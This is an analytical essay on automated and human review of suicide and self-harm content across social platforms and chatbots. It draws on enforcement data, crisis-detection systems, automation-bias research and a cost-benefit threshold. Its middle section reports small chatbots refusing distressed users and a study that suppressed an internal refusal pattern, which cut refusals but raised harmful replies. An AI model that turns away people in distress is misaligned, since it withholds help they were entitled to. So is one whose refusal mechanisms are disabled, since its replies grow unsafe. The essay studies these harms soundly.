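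The overview of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that 8 or 9 actions in 100 are mistaken. These figures cover all subjects worldwide, including spam, which is easier to recognise than despair. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company has begun to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement, so the 2025 error rates may change.

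Reversal rates also differ by language. Across all subjects, not only suicide, Instagram later reversed 6.7% of automated actions on English content in the EU, 21.3% on Dutch and 22.1% on Danish. A gap this large suggests that the software interprets Danish less accurately, although Danish speakers may just complain more.

Facebook and Instagram decide complaints in a median of 0.9 hours, and users who lose can go to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which the centre overturned 10 of the 18 removals for suicide or self-harm that it was able to examine. The overall error rate can't be inferred from 18 cases chosen by dissatisfied users. The average wait of 65 days is more informative. Even after that wait, the decisions don't bind the platforms, and in about two-thirds of its removal cases, across all subjects, the centre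 never received the post.

A person whose plea for help is removed for a day can lose far more than a seller whose advertisement is removed for a day, who loses a day's business. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversed decisions as a success for users. That seems fair for most subjects, but a plea for help may be restored too late.

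### Restriction without a word

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people, which companies call demotion. The person who wrote it may then think their friends read it and decided not to answer. That may hurt more than an open removal, where it is clear that the platform is responsible.

Instagram demoted 18,355 posts about suicide and self-injury in the EU in the first half of 2025, all of them automatically. It received three complaints and lifted none of the demotions. About one demotion in six thousand led to a complaint, compared with about one removal in ten. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone realised their post had been demoted, though some authors may not have minded, since people could still find the post if they looked for it. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that demotion is harmless.

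Demotion has an advantage over removal if it is designed to keep a distressing post away from strangers without hiding it from friends. Meta's figures don't distinguish between posts that stopped appearing in strangers' recommendations and posts that were ranked lower in the feeds of the author's friends.

### Losing the account

Suspending an account can cut a person off from a support group, private messages and friends they know only by username. Of the 525 people in Marchant and colleagues' survey who had lost an account over self-harm rules, 76% called the experience harmful or extremely harmful. Only 34% said the platform had clearly explained the reason. Someone who doesn't know which post caused the suspension can't avoid repeating it, and may decide it is safest never to mention the subject again.

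Losing such a group may help some members. About 39% of respondents had kept a separate account for mental health or recovery, and one interviewee said that theirs had made them feel less alone but had also kept them attached to being ill and fed a sense of competition. Closing a group where members compare injuries might help that person. But software that counts violations can't determine whether a particular member depends on the group or is getting worse because of it.

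Suspensions are also the hardest decisions for an outsider to check. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes over suspended accounts, on all subjects, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150. The centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of those cases. In most other cases it ruled for the user by default, so the user received a non-binding decision made without a review of the evidence.

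### When a chatbot turns away

Chatbots have their own forms of moderation, such as refusing to answer or ending the conversation, and either can leave a person in distress feeling shut out.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models replied to 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model judged whether each reply engaged with the person. It counted replies that only referred the person to a helpline as refusals. It also checked the replies for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring the distress, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

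Two small models often refused to respond to posts. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the collection, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, and the other five models hardly ever did. Replies could also be flawed when the models did engage. On the Reddit posts, 18% to 64% of replies, depending on the model, had at least one of the listed problems.

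The researchers then told the models what kind of suicidal or self-harm content a post contained. This is roughly what happens when a classifier passes a chatbot a flag that identifies a problem but not how to respond to it. Refusals fell, but the replies didn't get safer. On the Reddit posts, four of the eight models did worse, and GPT-4o-mini's share of problem replies rose from 39% to 57%. On one set of posts from X, the share of Google's Gemma-3-27B replies that contained inaccurate information rose from 14% to 63%. These errors included irrelevant support services and unnecessary advice to escalate.

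Instructions from clinicians worked much better. They explained how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and guide someone towards help. With the instructions alone, problem replies fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most often did so less. With both the label and the instructions, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a listed problem.

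Goel and colleagues also looked for the cause of the refusals in the internal activity of six of the models. They identified a pattern associated with refusal by comparing activity on harmful requests unrelated to suicide with activity on harmless ones. In the two models that refused most, this pattern predicted which suicidal posts they would refuse to answer, and suppressing it almost eliminated explicit refusals. These models therefore seem to refuse people in distress partly through the same mechanism that makes them refuse harmful requests. But suppressing the pattern also raised Phi-4-mini's rate of problem replies from 45% to 71% on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals.

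A language model judged all these replies, and nobody asked suicidal people how a refusal made them feel. The tests also used single messages, so they can't show what happens when a chatbot ends a long conversation. They do suggest that a chatbot can decline to give dangerous information and still keep talking to the person who asked for it, whereas a crude filter doesn't separate the two.

### The people who read the posts

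Leaving harmful material up until a moderator reviews it can also hurt the people who see it. In Marchant and colleagues' survey, about three-quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said that seeing such content had led them to harm themselves more severely. Some 83% had come across it without searching, and 86% had first seen it at 14 or younger. People already at greater risk may see more of this material, and the survey can't separate that from the material's effect. But a platform can't reasonably wait for perfect proof when thousands of people say that the material made them worse.

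Half of the respondents thought the restrictions platforms introduced in 2019 had made social media safer. Several interviewees remembered how easy it used to be to find graphic images and were glad of the change. So moderation also protects many of the people it silences.

Platforms have often acted too slowly rather than too quickly. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) cites a study that found posts mentioning self-harm on Twitter rose by 500% between October 2021 and August 2022, even though the company banned content glorifying self-harm. *Exploring self-harm on Twitter X* found that the company had blocked only 8.3% of the self-harm tweets in the study's sample, and only after they had attracted many views and reactions. The blocked tweets weren't consistently the more disturbing ones. Requiring a person to approve each removal could lengthen these delays.

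The volume of posts is also a serious difficulty, but for suicide and eating disorder content it justifies automated searching better than automated removal. Instagram removed 14.3 million posts of all kinds in the EU in six months, 86% of them by software, and no workforce could read everything people upload to find such posts. Checking what the software has already picked out is a much smaller job. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 86,672 automated removals under the suicide and eating disorder rules, the work would take about 7,200 hours, or roughly eight people working full-time for the six months. Covering every language at night would take considerably more, but Meta already has 635 reviewers for German alone across Facebook and Instagram.

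Reading about suicide all day can distress those reviewers. Krishnan and colleagues took this risk seriously even with experienced psychiatrists, who had no targets, could stop a session at any time, and reported no ill effects. A contractor facing a queue of urgent posts may not have that freedom. Meta requires the firms that employ its reviewers to provide psychological support, including a 24-hour service, but its report doesn't show how many reviewers need the support or whether it works. Automation can spare people the worst images, and any rule that requires more human review should take the harm to reviewers into account.

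### Should encouragement be exempt?

The case against unsupervised removal is weakest for material that encourages suicide. The person who wrote it isn't asking for help, the person reading it may be in immediate danger, and any delay in removing it allows more time for harm. If software could reliably recognise encouragement, it would be hard to justify waiting for a moderator before removing it.

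The software must identify encouragement before the exemption can apply, and it can mistake other kinds of post for encouragement. A victim might share a cruel message to ask for support, and a charity might quote one to show what abuse looks like. Neither Krishnan and colleagues nor Qadir and colleagues tested whether a classifier can separate encouragement from distress, because their categories don't include encouragement. Someone who encourages suicide may also be suicidal, for instance if two people are urging each other on. Taking the post down would still be right, but a person should review the poster's other writing.

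Automatically removing copies is a much better candidate for exemption. Meta uses matching software to find identical or nearly identical versions of material that it has already judged to break its rules. If a person made the original judgement, removing copies of a video applies that person's decision. The match still needs to be close, because a news report or a bereaved parent's post may contain part of the same video.

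For new posts, a sensible compromise is to let software briefly hide suspected encouragement of suicide while a person checks it. This protects readers immediately and limits the damage if the software is wrong. The rule would be a poor one for cries for help, because hiding them even briefly may come at the worst possible time.

### A live broadcast

These interests conflict directly in a live broadcast. Suppose a man streaming to 40 people says he intends to kill himself tonight. The viewers include friends and strangers, and a few are teenagers. A classifier flags the stream within seconds.

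Ending a suicidal man's livestream immediately would prevent viewers from seeing or recording a death, or urging him on. It would also cut off the friends who are trying to talk to him, and might remove the only clue to where he is. In the Rock Hill case, the man might have died if the stream had been cut automatically.

Leaving the stream alone isn't acceptable either. It is better to limit the audience while keeping his friends connected. Software can immediately stop recommending the video to strangers, block sharing and hide comments that appear to goad him, and it can send an urgent alert to a reviewer. He can still speak, and the reviewer can undo all of these restrictions. If he begins to harm himself, the reviewer can end the public broadcast but keep the video available to whoever is trying to reach him.

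This depends on a reviewer arriving within a minute or two. The platform has to decide in advance whether to expose the viewers or abandon the man if none does, and a classifier score can't settle that choice. Once the emergency is over, nobody can help him by watching a recording, so software should remove every copy it can find after a person has confirmed what the recording shows.

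## What human review adds and where it fails

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can stop an alert about a novelist's draft, but will also sometimes dismiss an alert about someone in danger. The third premise of the argument for the prohibition is that human review prevents enough harm to justify its use. Whether this is true depends on how often reviewers stop false alerts, how often they dismiss real ones, and how many conversations they have to read.

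### The effect of a second reading

In the earlier illustration, a detector running across a million chatbot users correctly flagged 1,350 people in a week and wrongly flagged about 30,950. Suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation and approve 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags | 1,350 | 30,950 | 4% |
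| Reviewers approve | 1,215 | 1,548 | 44% |
| Reviewers reject | 135 | 29,402 | 0.5% |

The reviewers prevent about 29,400 wrong alerts, although more than half of the alerts they approve are still wrong. They also reject correct alerts for 135 people at risk, in addition to the 150 the software never flagged. Together, the software and reviewers find 81% of the people at risk, down from 90% with the software alone. Review therefore prevents about 218 wrong alerts for each extra person missed. That looks worthwhile if an alert means a police visit, but not if it means a helpline banner.

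Reviewing 32,300 conversations at five minutes each would take about 2,700 hours, or a week's work for 67 full-time staff. If the million or more people in NPR's estimate are 0.15% of the chatbot's weekly users, ChatGPT has at least 670 million weekly users. Covering all of them at the same rates would take about 45,000 reviewers. A company facing that workload will probably raise its threshold for flagging conversations until its reviewers can keep up, and so miss more people at risk, whose conversations no reviewer will see.

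The 90% and 5% figures are invented, and applying them to flagged cases assumes that the messages the software misjudged are no harder for a person to judge than any others. This is probably too optimistic, since reviewers and software both work from the same ambiguous words. If reviewers approved 20% of the false flags, about 6,190 wrong alerts would go out, and only 16% of all alerts would be right.

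### A crisis team with software

The American telehealth company Cerebral built a system called CMD-1 to find urgent messages among the thousands that patients send to their clinicians each day. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. Every ten minutes, the software collects the latest messages and scores those that contain any of 275 words and phrases common in crises. It posts the high-scoring messages to a channel that crisis specialists watch, with a link to each patient's chart. A specialist reads the message, decides what to do and marks the flag as right or wrong. Staff still read the messages that CMD-1 doesn't flag, so the software only changes which ones they read first.

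In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% showed signs of a crisis, meaning suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence or thoughts of killing someone else. CMD-1 flagged about 97% of these, and 66% of its flags were correct. The daily median wait for a specialist to deal with a flagged message ranged from 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before CMD-1. Specialists took a minute or less of the new waiting time, and much of the rest came from the software's ten-minute schedule.

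Human review can therefore be very fast if reviewers have few cases and are already on duty. The published rates imply about 780 flags in the month, or about 175 a week, compared with 32,300 a week in the illustration.

Before setting the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one crisis. The team then decided to treat a miss as 20 times as bad as a false flag. That ratio is reasonable when a false flag only takes up a specialist's time, but it can't be carried over to a system that alerts relatives.

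Staff found 17 crises that CMD-1 missed during their ordinary reading of messages, but any crisis that both the software and the staff overlooked isn't counted. The old waiting time is an average and the new one a median, so a few messages that used to wait for days would exaggerate the improvement. Swaminathan and colleagues also didn't measure whether faster replies prevented suicide attempts. They cite a similar improvement at the helpline Crisis Text Line, where a model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

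### Moderators inside the conversation

Supportiv, another American company, runs anonymous group chats for up to five people with similar problems, with a trained moderator taking part. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) examines a year of these chats. When the software flags a message, the moderator considers it in context and, if it seems serious, asks the user directly whether they want to kill themselves now. Anyone who says yes, or who can't commit to staying safe for the next 24 hours, leaves the group and is shown a page of crisis services. For these users, the moderator followed up an average of 71 seconds after the flag, and the crisis page appeared about four minutes after the moderator's last question.

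The software and the moderators agreed on 90.3% of chats, but software that never flagged anybody would have agreed with the moderators on 91.5%, because they found no suicidal thoughts in that share of chats. Corrected for chance, the agreement was about 0.55, close to the 0.57 among the psychologists who labelled MindGuard's test messages.

The moderators' disagreements with the software show that they didn't just approve whatever it suggested. They rejected 14,735 of its 27,337 flags, or 54%. Because they were already taking part in the chats, they were also able to find suicidal thoughts in 1,799 chats that the software hadn't flagged.

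The study can't show whether the moderators rejected the right flags, because it uses their decisions as the correct answers. Everyone who wrote it works or used to work for Supportiv. It also doesn't follow users after they reach the crisis page. A user who knows that an honest "yes" will end the conversation with their peers also has a reason to say no.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an opt-in service that alerts a friend or relative, in May 2026. Trained staff aim to review each case within an hour. Of the three services, Trusted Contact has the least public evidence behind it.

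OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that nobody will review a conversation for this feature or notify the contact unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. In the sample alert, OpenAI tells the contact that the system may have misread the user and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. OpenAI also says the feature is not an emergency service.

Because people have to opt in, the feature can't help anyone who hasn't heard of it. When an NPR producer asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. In September 2026, it didn't work in voice conversations. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency.

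OpenAI's announcement and help page include no figures on how many flags the reviewers reject or how often they meet the one-hour target. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the review filters out most false flags or hardly any.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers who approve a flag mainly because the software raised it add little beyond delay. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors, following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. A reviewer could make the first error by approving a false flag, and the second by passing over a worrying message that the software scored as safe.

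Wrong suggestions from software can make reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The drop could be much smaller in ordinary practice, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and made the first ten right to build trust. Diagnosing autism is closer to judging a person's state of mind, and one experiment on it found a smaller drop. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct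 diagnosis and 40% when it didn't.

The most relevant experiment concerns the choice between medical help and the police. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random and trained one model to recommend the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

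Without AI advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. With the biased model's recommendations, clinicians' odds of choosing the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The effect on non-experts was at least as large, but being a clinician gave little protection against the model's bias.

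Rewording the model's advice helped much more. When the model only flagged a call for risk of violence, instead of telling participants to call the police, the bias disappeared from their decisions. The experiment used written summaries that stated the man's race, and participants' answers had no real consequences. Even so, the result supports designing software to show reviewers what it detected without recommending a response.

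### Too many flags

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop taking flags seriously. In the illustration, they would see about 23 false flags for every correct one, so they would soon expect each new flag to be false.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of suicide-risk alerts in American neurology clinics. When a patient checked in, a model used their health records to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the clinician got either a pop-up or a small notice in the patient's on-screen summary. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk after 42% of the pop-ups and 4% of the notices.

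The clinicians who ignored the alerts may have had a better idea of the risk than the model did, and the trial doesn't show that they were careless. The predicted risks averaged just over 3%, and at that rate about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within the month. The records show no attempts in either group, though some patients may have gone to other hospitals.

Too little time makes both kinds of mistake more likely. Ten reviewers working 40 hours each would have about 45 seconds for each of the 32,300 cases in the illustration, which isn't enough to read a long conversation. They could finish the queue by approving nearly every case or rejecting nearly every case. *The humanitarian AI paradox*, a paper on mental health work in humanitarian crises, warns that automation bias may increase under time pressure and among non-specialist workers.

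Better software could reduce the burden on reviewers. Shelat and colleagues report that the organisers of a research competition on suicide risk rejected yes-or-no flags because these identify more people than anyone can respond to. The organisers asked instead for graded levels of risk, and later for the passages behind each judgement, so that reviewers could see why the software had flagged a post. Highlighting these passages saves time, but it may lead a hurried reviewer to skip a friend's reply that shows the post was a joke.

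### Training and context

Supportiv describes its moderators' training as "sub-clinical", which may matter less for detection than it seems. Three people trained by Cerebral's crisis specialists to label messages all agreed on 93% of a sample of 300. Clinical knowledge probably matters more in the next step, deciding what kind of help would benefit the person.

A lack of context is harder to fix. Cerebral's specialists can open the patient's chart, and Supportiv's moderators can ask a question, but a reviewer at a social network or chatbot company usually has only the text. If someone types only "I can't do this any more", the reviewer may not be able to tell what "this" is, while asking might take a minute. A chatbot could ask on the reviewer's behalf and pass on the answer, which would be more useful than a second opinion on the same message.

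### Delay and privacy

An hour is much longer than Supportiv's 71 seconds. Supportiv and Cerebral can respond quickly because their staff are already on duty within the service, while a general chatbot company has to bring in a stranger. OpenAI makes the delay matter less by having ChatGPT encourage the user to contact the friend right away, so only the company's alert has to wait, but this doesn't help people who are unable to reach out.

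Review also requires staff to read very private messages. In the illustration, they would read the conversations of about 30,950 people who are not at risk to spare 29,400 of them a wrong alert. Many of these people would probably rather have a stranger read their conversations than have an alert sent to their mother, but some would not, and nobody can ask them beforehand unless the feature is opt-in.

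The three services expose people to different degrees. Supportiv doesn't collect names. Cerebral's patients write to their own healthcare provider, so they can expect staff to read their messages. ChatGPT users may feel they are talking to a machine, which makes OpenAI's warning especially important. A company could hide names and show reviewers only the flagged passage, but this would remove some of the context they need to recognise a false flag.

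### Green's critique

If reviewers often defer, rush or lack context, a rule requiring human review could make a bad system look safe. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is already happening in government. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, as the GDPR does, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of those seven precisely defined "meaningful" involvement.

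Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them three times as often as they should have. American judges have often overridden software that recommended releasing a defendant, usually to keep the defendant in jail, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining the software's advice can make people trust it more when it's wrong.

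His second objection is that oversight protects the institution. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. The detector in the illustration is also wrong about 96% of the time when it flags someone. A company could answer criticism of such a detector by pointing to its reviewers, then blame a contractor when a needless police visit goes badly.

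The evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as mixed and cites other cases in which operators caught a machine's mistakes. Reviewers of suicide flags at least don't approve them all. Cerebral's specialists rejected about a third of CMD-1's flags, and Supportiv's moderators rejected more than half of the flags they reviewed.

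The type of task probably matters too. A judge who disagrees with a forecast of reoffending is making another forecast, and can't check it that day. A reviewer who disagrees with a detector can reread the conversation and see that the user was quoting a song. Green's critique should therefore apply more strongly to software that predicts suicide attempts than to software that detects suicidal thoughts. I wouldn't rely heavily on this distinction, because the London police could check their matches by comparing the two faces, and they still believed far too many of them.

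Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and win public approval before it starts. He thinks an agency that can't provide this evidence should leave the algorithm out of the decision. His argument therefore doesn't support a company that wants to automate calls to the police, and it also counts against making those calls with a poor classifier and a tired reviewer.

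### What review must include

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. They think someone who meets the first three is also morally responsible for the decision. This partly answers Green's worry about scapegoats, because a company that gives a contractor 45 seconds and no context can't fairly blame the contractor for the result.

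For suicide flags, these conditions translate into five practical requirements.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse. No proposed action should go ahead until a reviewer approves it, and refusing must be as easy as approving. If an employer punishes reviewers for missed suicides but never for needless alerts, they will approve almost everything.

The company has to set its threshold and staffing together so that reviewers have time to read the whole exchange and take breaks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that reviewers need to stay motivated and attentive, which is hard when nearly every case is a false alarm.

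Reviewers need practice with jokes, lyrics, fiction and indirect expressions of despair in the language they are reading, and they should know how often the software is wrong. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm better if they must make a preliminary judgement before seeing its suggestion.

Reviewers need to see at least the surrounding conversation. Before taking serious action, they should also be able to ask the person a question, unless the danger is too immediate to wait for an answer.

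**Recorded outcomes.** Someone has to find out whether the decisions were right.

The table compares the three services on these requirements.

| Requirement | CMD-1 | Supportiv | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | About 25 flags a day for the team | Moderator already in the chat | Workload not stated |
| Training | Crisis specialists | Sub-clinical, with continuous supervision | "Specially trained", without details |
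| Context | Message and patient's chart | Live chat and the user's answers | The conversation |
| Recorded outcomes | Whether each flag was right | Whether moderators agreed, and referrals | No figures in the announcement or help page |

All three give reviewers the authority to refuse but are weakest at recording outcomes. Cerebral comes closest to a useful record because its specialists press a button to mark each flag as right or wrong, but those marks don't show how the patient was doing a month later.

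A high rejection rate can't replace such a record, although European regulators have treated frequent disagreement with the software as a sign of real review. Suppose the reviewers in the illustration rejected half of all flags at random. They would look independent, but they would dismiss the flags on 675 people at risk, and the share of correct alerts would stay at 4%. To detect this, a company would have to follow up a sample of both rejected and approved cases. It could also slip cases with known answers into the queue and count how many the reviewers get right.

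## Which automated actions can be justified

Someone could accept the first three premises and still oppose a general prohibition. Even if most flags are wrong, a ban on acting without review could stop a company with a good classifier and a gentle response from helping people. The fourth premise is that a general prohibition works better than judging each system on its merits. To test it, we first need to know when acting without review would be justified if only the results mattered.

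### When acting does more good than harm

Let p be the probability that a flagged person is truly at risk. If they are, acting brings a net benefit B, which is the good it does them minus any harm. If they aren't, acting does them harm C. Over many cases, a share p of the people gain B and the remaining 1 − p lose C, so acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so acting is worthwhile when

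p > C ÷ (B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is a probability, so a company can compare a classifier's score with it only if the score is well calibrated.

The values of B and C in this table are invented. The last column applies them to 100 flags, of which four are correct, about the same rate as for the detector in the earlier illustration.

| Action | B | C | Worthwhile when p exceeds | Result of 100 flags, 4 of them right |
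|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 99 | 1 | 1% | (4 × 99) − (96 × 1) = +300 |
| Police visit | 4 | 1 | 20% | (4 × 4) − (96 × 1) = −80 |

With the same flags, the helpline message does good overall and the police visit does harm. Each row's values are in its own unit, the harm of one mistaken message or one mistaken visit, so they can't be used to conclude that a message helps a suicidal person more than a visit does. Only the ratio of B to C affects the threshold.

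B is an average over everyone at risk whom the police visit, including people who would have survived anyway and people the visit makes worse, so a ratio of 4 can be reasonable even though a visit could save a life. Someone who thinks the average benefit is more than 24 times the harm of a mistaken visit should accept automatic visits even when only 4% of flags are right. Nobody has measured this ratio, and much of the disagreement about automation is about how large it is.

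Human review works by raising p, the share of alerts that are correct. In the previous section's example, careful reviewers raised it from 4% to 44%, well above the 20% needed to justify a police visit. Less careful reviewers raised it only to 16%, so on these values a company with reviewers like that shouldn't send police at all.

A helpline message passes its threshold without review, so the staff time and the loss of privacy would be hard to justify.

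Services already make choices like this. Cerebral's 20-to-1 ratio corresponds to a decision threshold of about 5% for having a specialist read a message. The lower thresholds given earlier for phone calls and therapy come from *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, in which Ross, Zuromski and colleagues estimated them from published data on suicide and health costs.

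### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats people who asked for alerts the same as people who never heard of them. It also has no separate term for dignity. Someone who finds two officers at the door because of a private message may feel humiliated even if the visit goes well. A company could add this humiliation to C, but it would be guessing how much it matters to someone it has never met.

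People also weigh mistakes differently. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a prediction model should accommodate this, since some clinicians and patients worry more about missing a crisis and others about intervening needlessly. A platform that applies one threshold to millions of users can't ask each person which mistake worries them more, as a clinician can.

C is also an average, and a mistake can harm some people far more than the average. Suppose a police visit does ten times the usual harm to one person, perhaps because officers in their area often treat people like them roughly. With B still at 4 and C now at 10, the decision threshold for that person is 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. A company that uses 20% for everyone will send police to people like this at far too low a predicted risk.

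B is the least certain quantity, and it can be negative. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. Some received their usual care, while others were also offered either care management or online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who self-harm. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered the training. The difference for care management could easily be chance, but the increase with the training was statistically significant.

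Both programmes were voluntary, mostly online and based on treatments that work in fuller form, so most people would have expected them to be harmless at worst. If B is negative, no value of p justifies acting, even with a perfect classifier. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers' narrower conclusion that these low-intensity versions had no benefit over usual care and that the result is not an argument against looking for people at risk.

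### What software can offer alone

Mild automated help therefore needs evidence too, and there is some. In 2017, Koko, an app where anonymous users help one another with stressful situations, ran a randomised trial of a short automated step, described in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019). A classifier screened posts for signs of a crisis. If its confidence was above 0.95, its classification stood without human review. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post, which took them 77 seconds on average.

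All 1,580 people flagged saw a list of crisis services. Half of them were also asked how likely they were to use it. Those who said they were unlikely to use it could pick a reason from a menu and read a short reply. For example, someone afraid that a helpline would send the police read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

Hours later, among those who answered a follow-up question, 48.9% of this group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who had seen only the list. Only 41% of participants answered. If none of the others had used a crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, which is still a gain, though smaller. The outcome was self-reported, one of the researchers co-founded Koko, and using a crisis service doesn't necessarily make someone safer. Because both groups saw the list, the trial also can't show whether the list itself helped.

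About a third of the people Koko flagged denied being in crisis. Half of these said the software had misread them, and the other half said they had been writing about somebody else. Among those who said they had been misread and later answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Some may have denied a crisis because they feared what would happen next, so a company can't count every denial as a false positive.

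*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch trial modelled on Koko's, had less encouraging results. It recruited people whose answers to a helpline's online self-test showed severe suicidal thoughts and who didn't expect to contact the helpline. Half read a message tailored to their reason for holding back, and the others read general advice. Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the general group clicked through to the helpline, so tailoring made no difference to whether people clicked. It did make them rate themselves as slightly more likely to get in touch later.

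Usually, fewer than 10% of people who take that self-test continue to the contact page. In the trial, about a third of each group did, even though participants had said they were reluctant. Both groups ended on a page with only two buttons, one to leave and one to reach the helpline. The study's volunteers may have been unusual, but a plain, well-placed button could matter more than persuasive wording.

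### Do the messages appear when they should?

A helpline message can help only if it appears. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Ash is trained to give crisis contacts itself, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and triggers a banner with crisis services.

Another language model searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and picked out 800. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists read the rest and found genuine risk in 80, so the classifier had missed at least that many. The chatbot had still given crisis contacts in 77 of the 80, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm and not suicide. One user had written in a private code that the classifier couldn't interpret but the chatbot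 could.

The true number of misses could be higher, because no psychologist read the 19,200 conversations that the searching model did not flag. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot. The researchers counted missing messages but not unnecessary ones, so the audit can't show how often the banner appeared to people who didn't need it. It is still good evidence that two imperfect layers miss much less than one.

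General chatbots do worse in simulations. In the October 2026 TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on research by the company Scale AI. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 conversations and list what a good reply to each would contain. Three AI judges then marked replies from 25 models against those lists. When models fully recognised a crisis, they still left out at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time.

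Most of the replies counted in that figure did mention some route to a person, although UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* treats it as the share of tests in which chatbots didn't direct people to help. In 18% of these cases the final reply mentioned no such route, and in 5.5% there was none anywhere in the conversation. Those are about 6% and 2% of all the recognised crises. The typical model met 94.5% of the clinicians' criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those for calming the situation.

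A banner that appears regardless of what the chatbot writes would cover many of these gaps. Anthropic's banner directs people to phone, text and chat services for their region through its partner ThroughLine, while Claude is meant to stay supportive. It seems wise to show the banner for fiction about suicide too. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes tests in which chatbots reliably pointed users to support in obvious crises but often treated a request for a story about the user's own death as an ordinary writing task.

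Nobody has shown that these banners save lives. According to UA.News, the Crisis Text Line told TIME that people have reached it through chatbots, but that it is unclear how well such referrals work. The case for automating the banners rests on C being very small and B probably being positive. Companies that already show the banner to huge numbers of people could test whether B is positive by randomly varying the design, as Koko did, and measuring how many people make contact.

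### People die when no alert goes out

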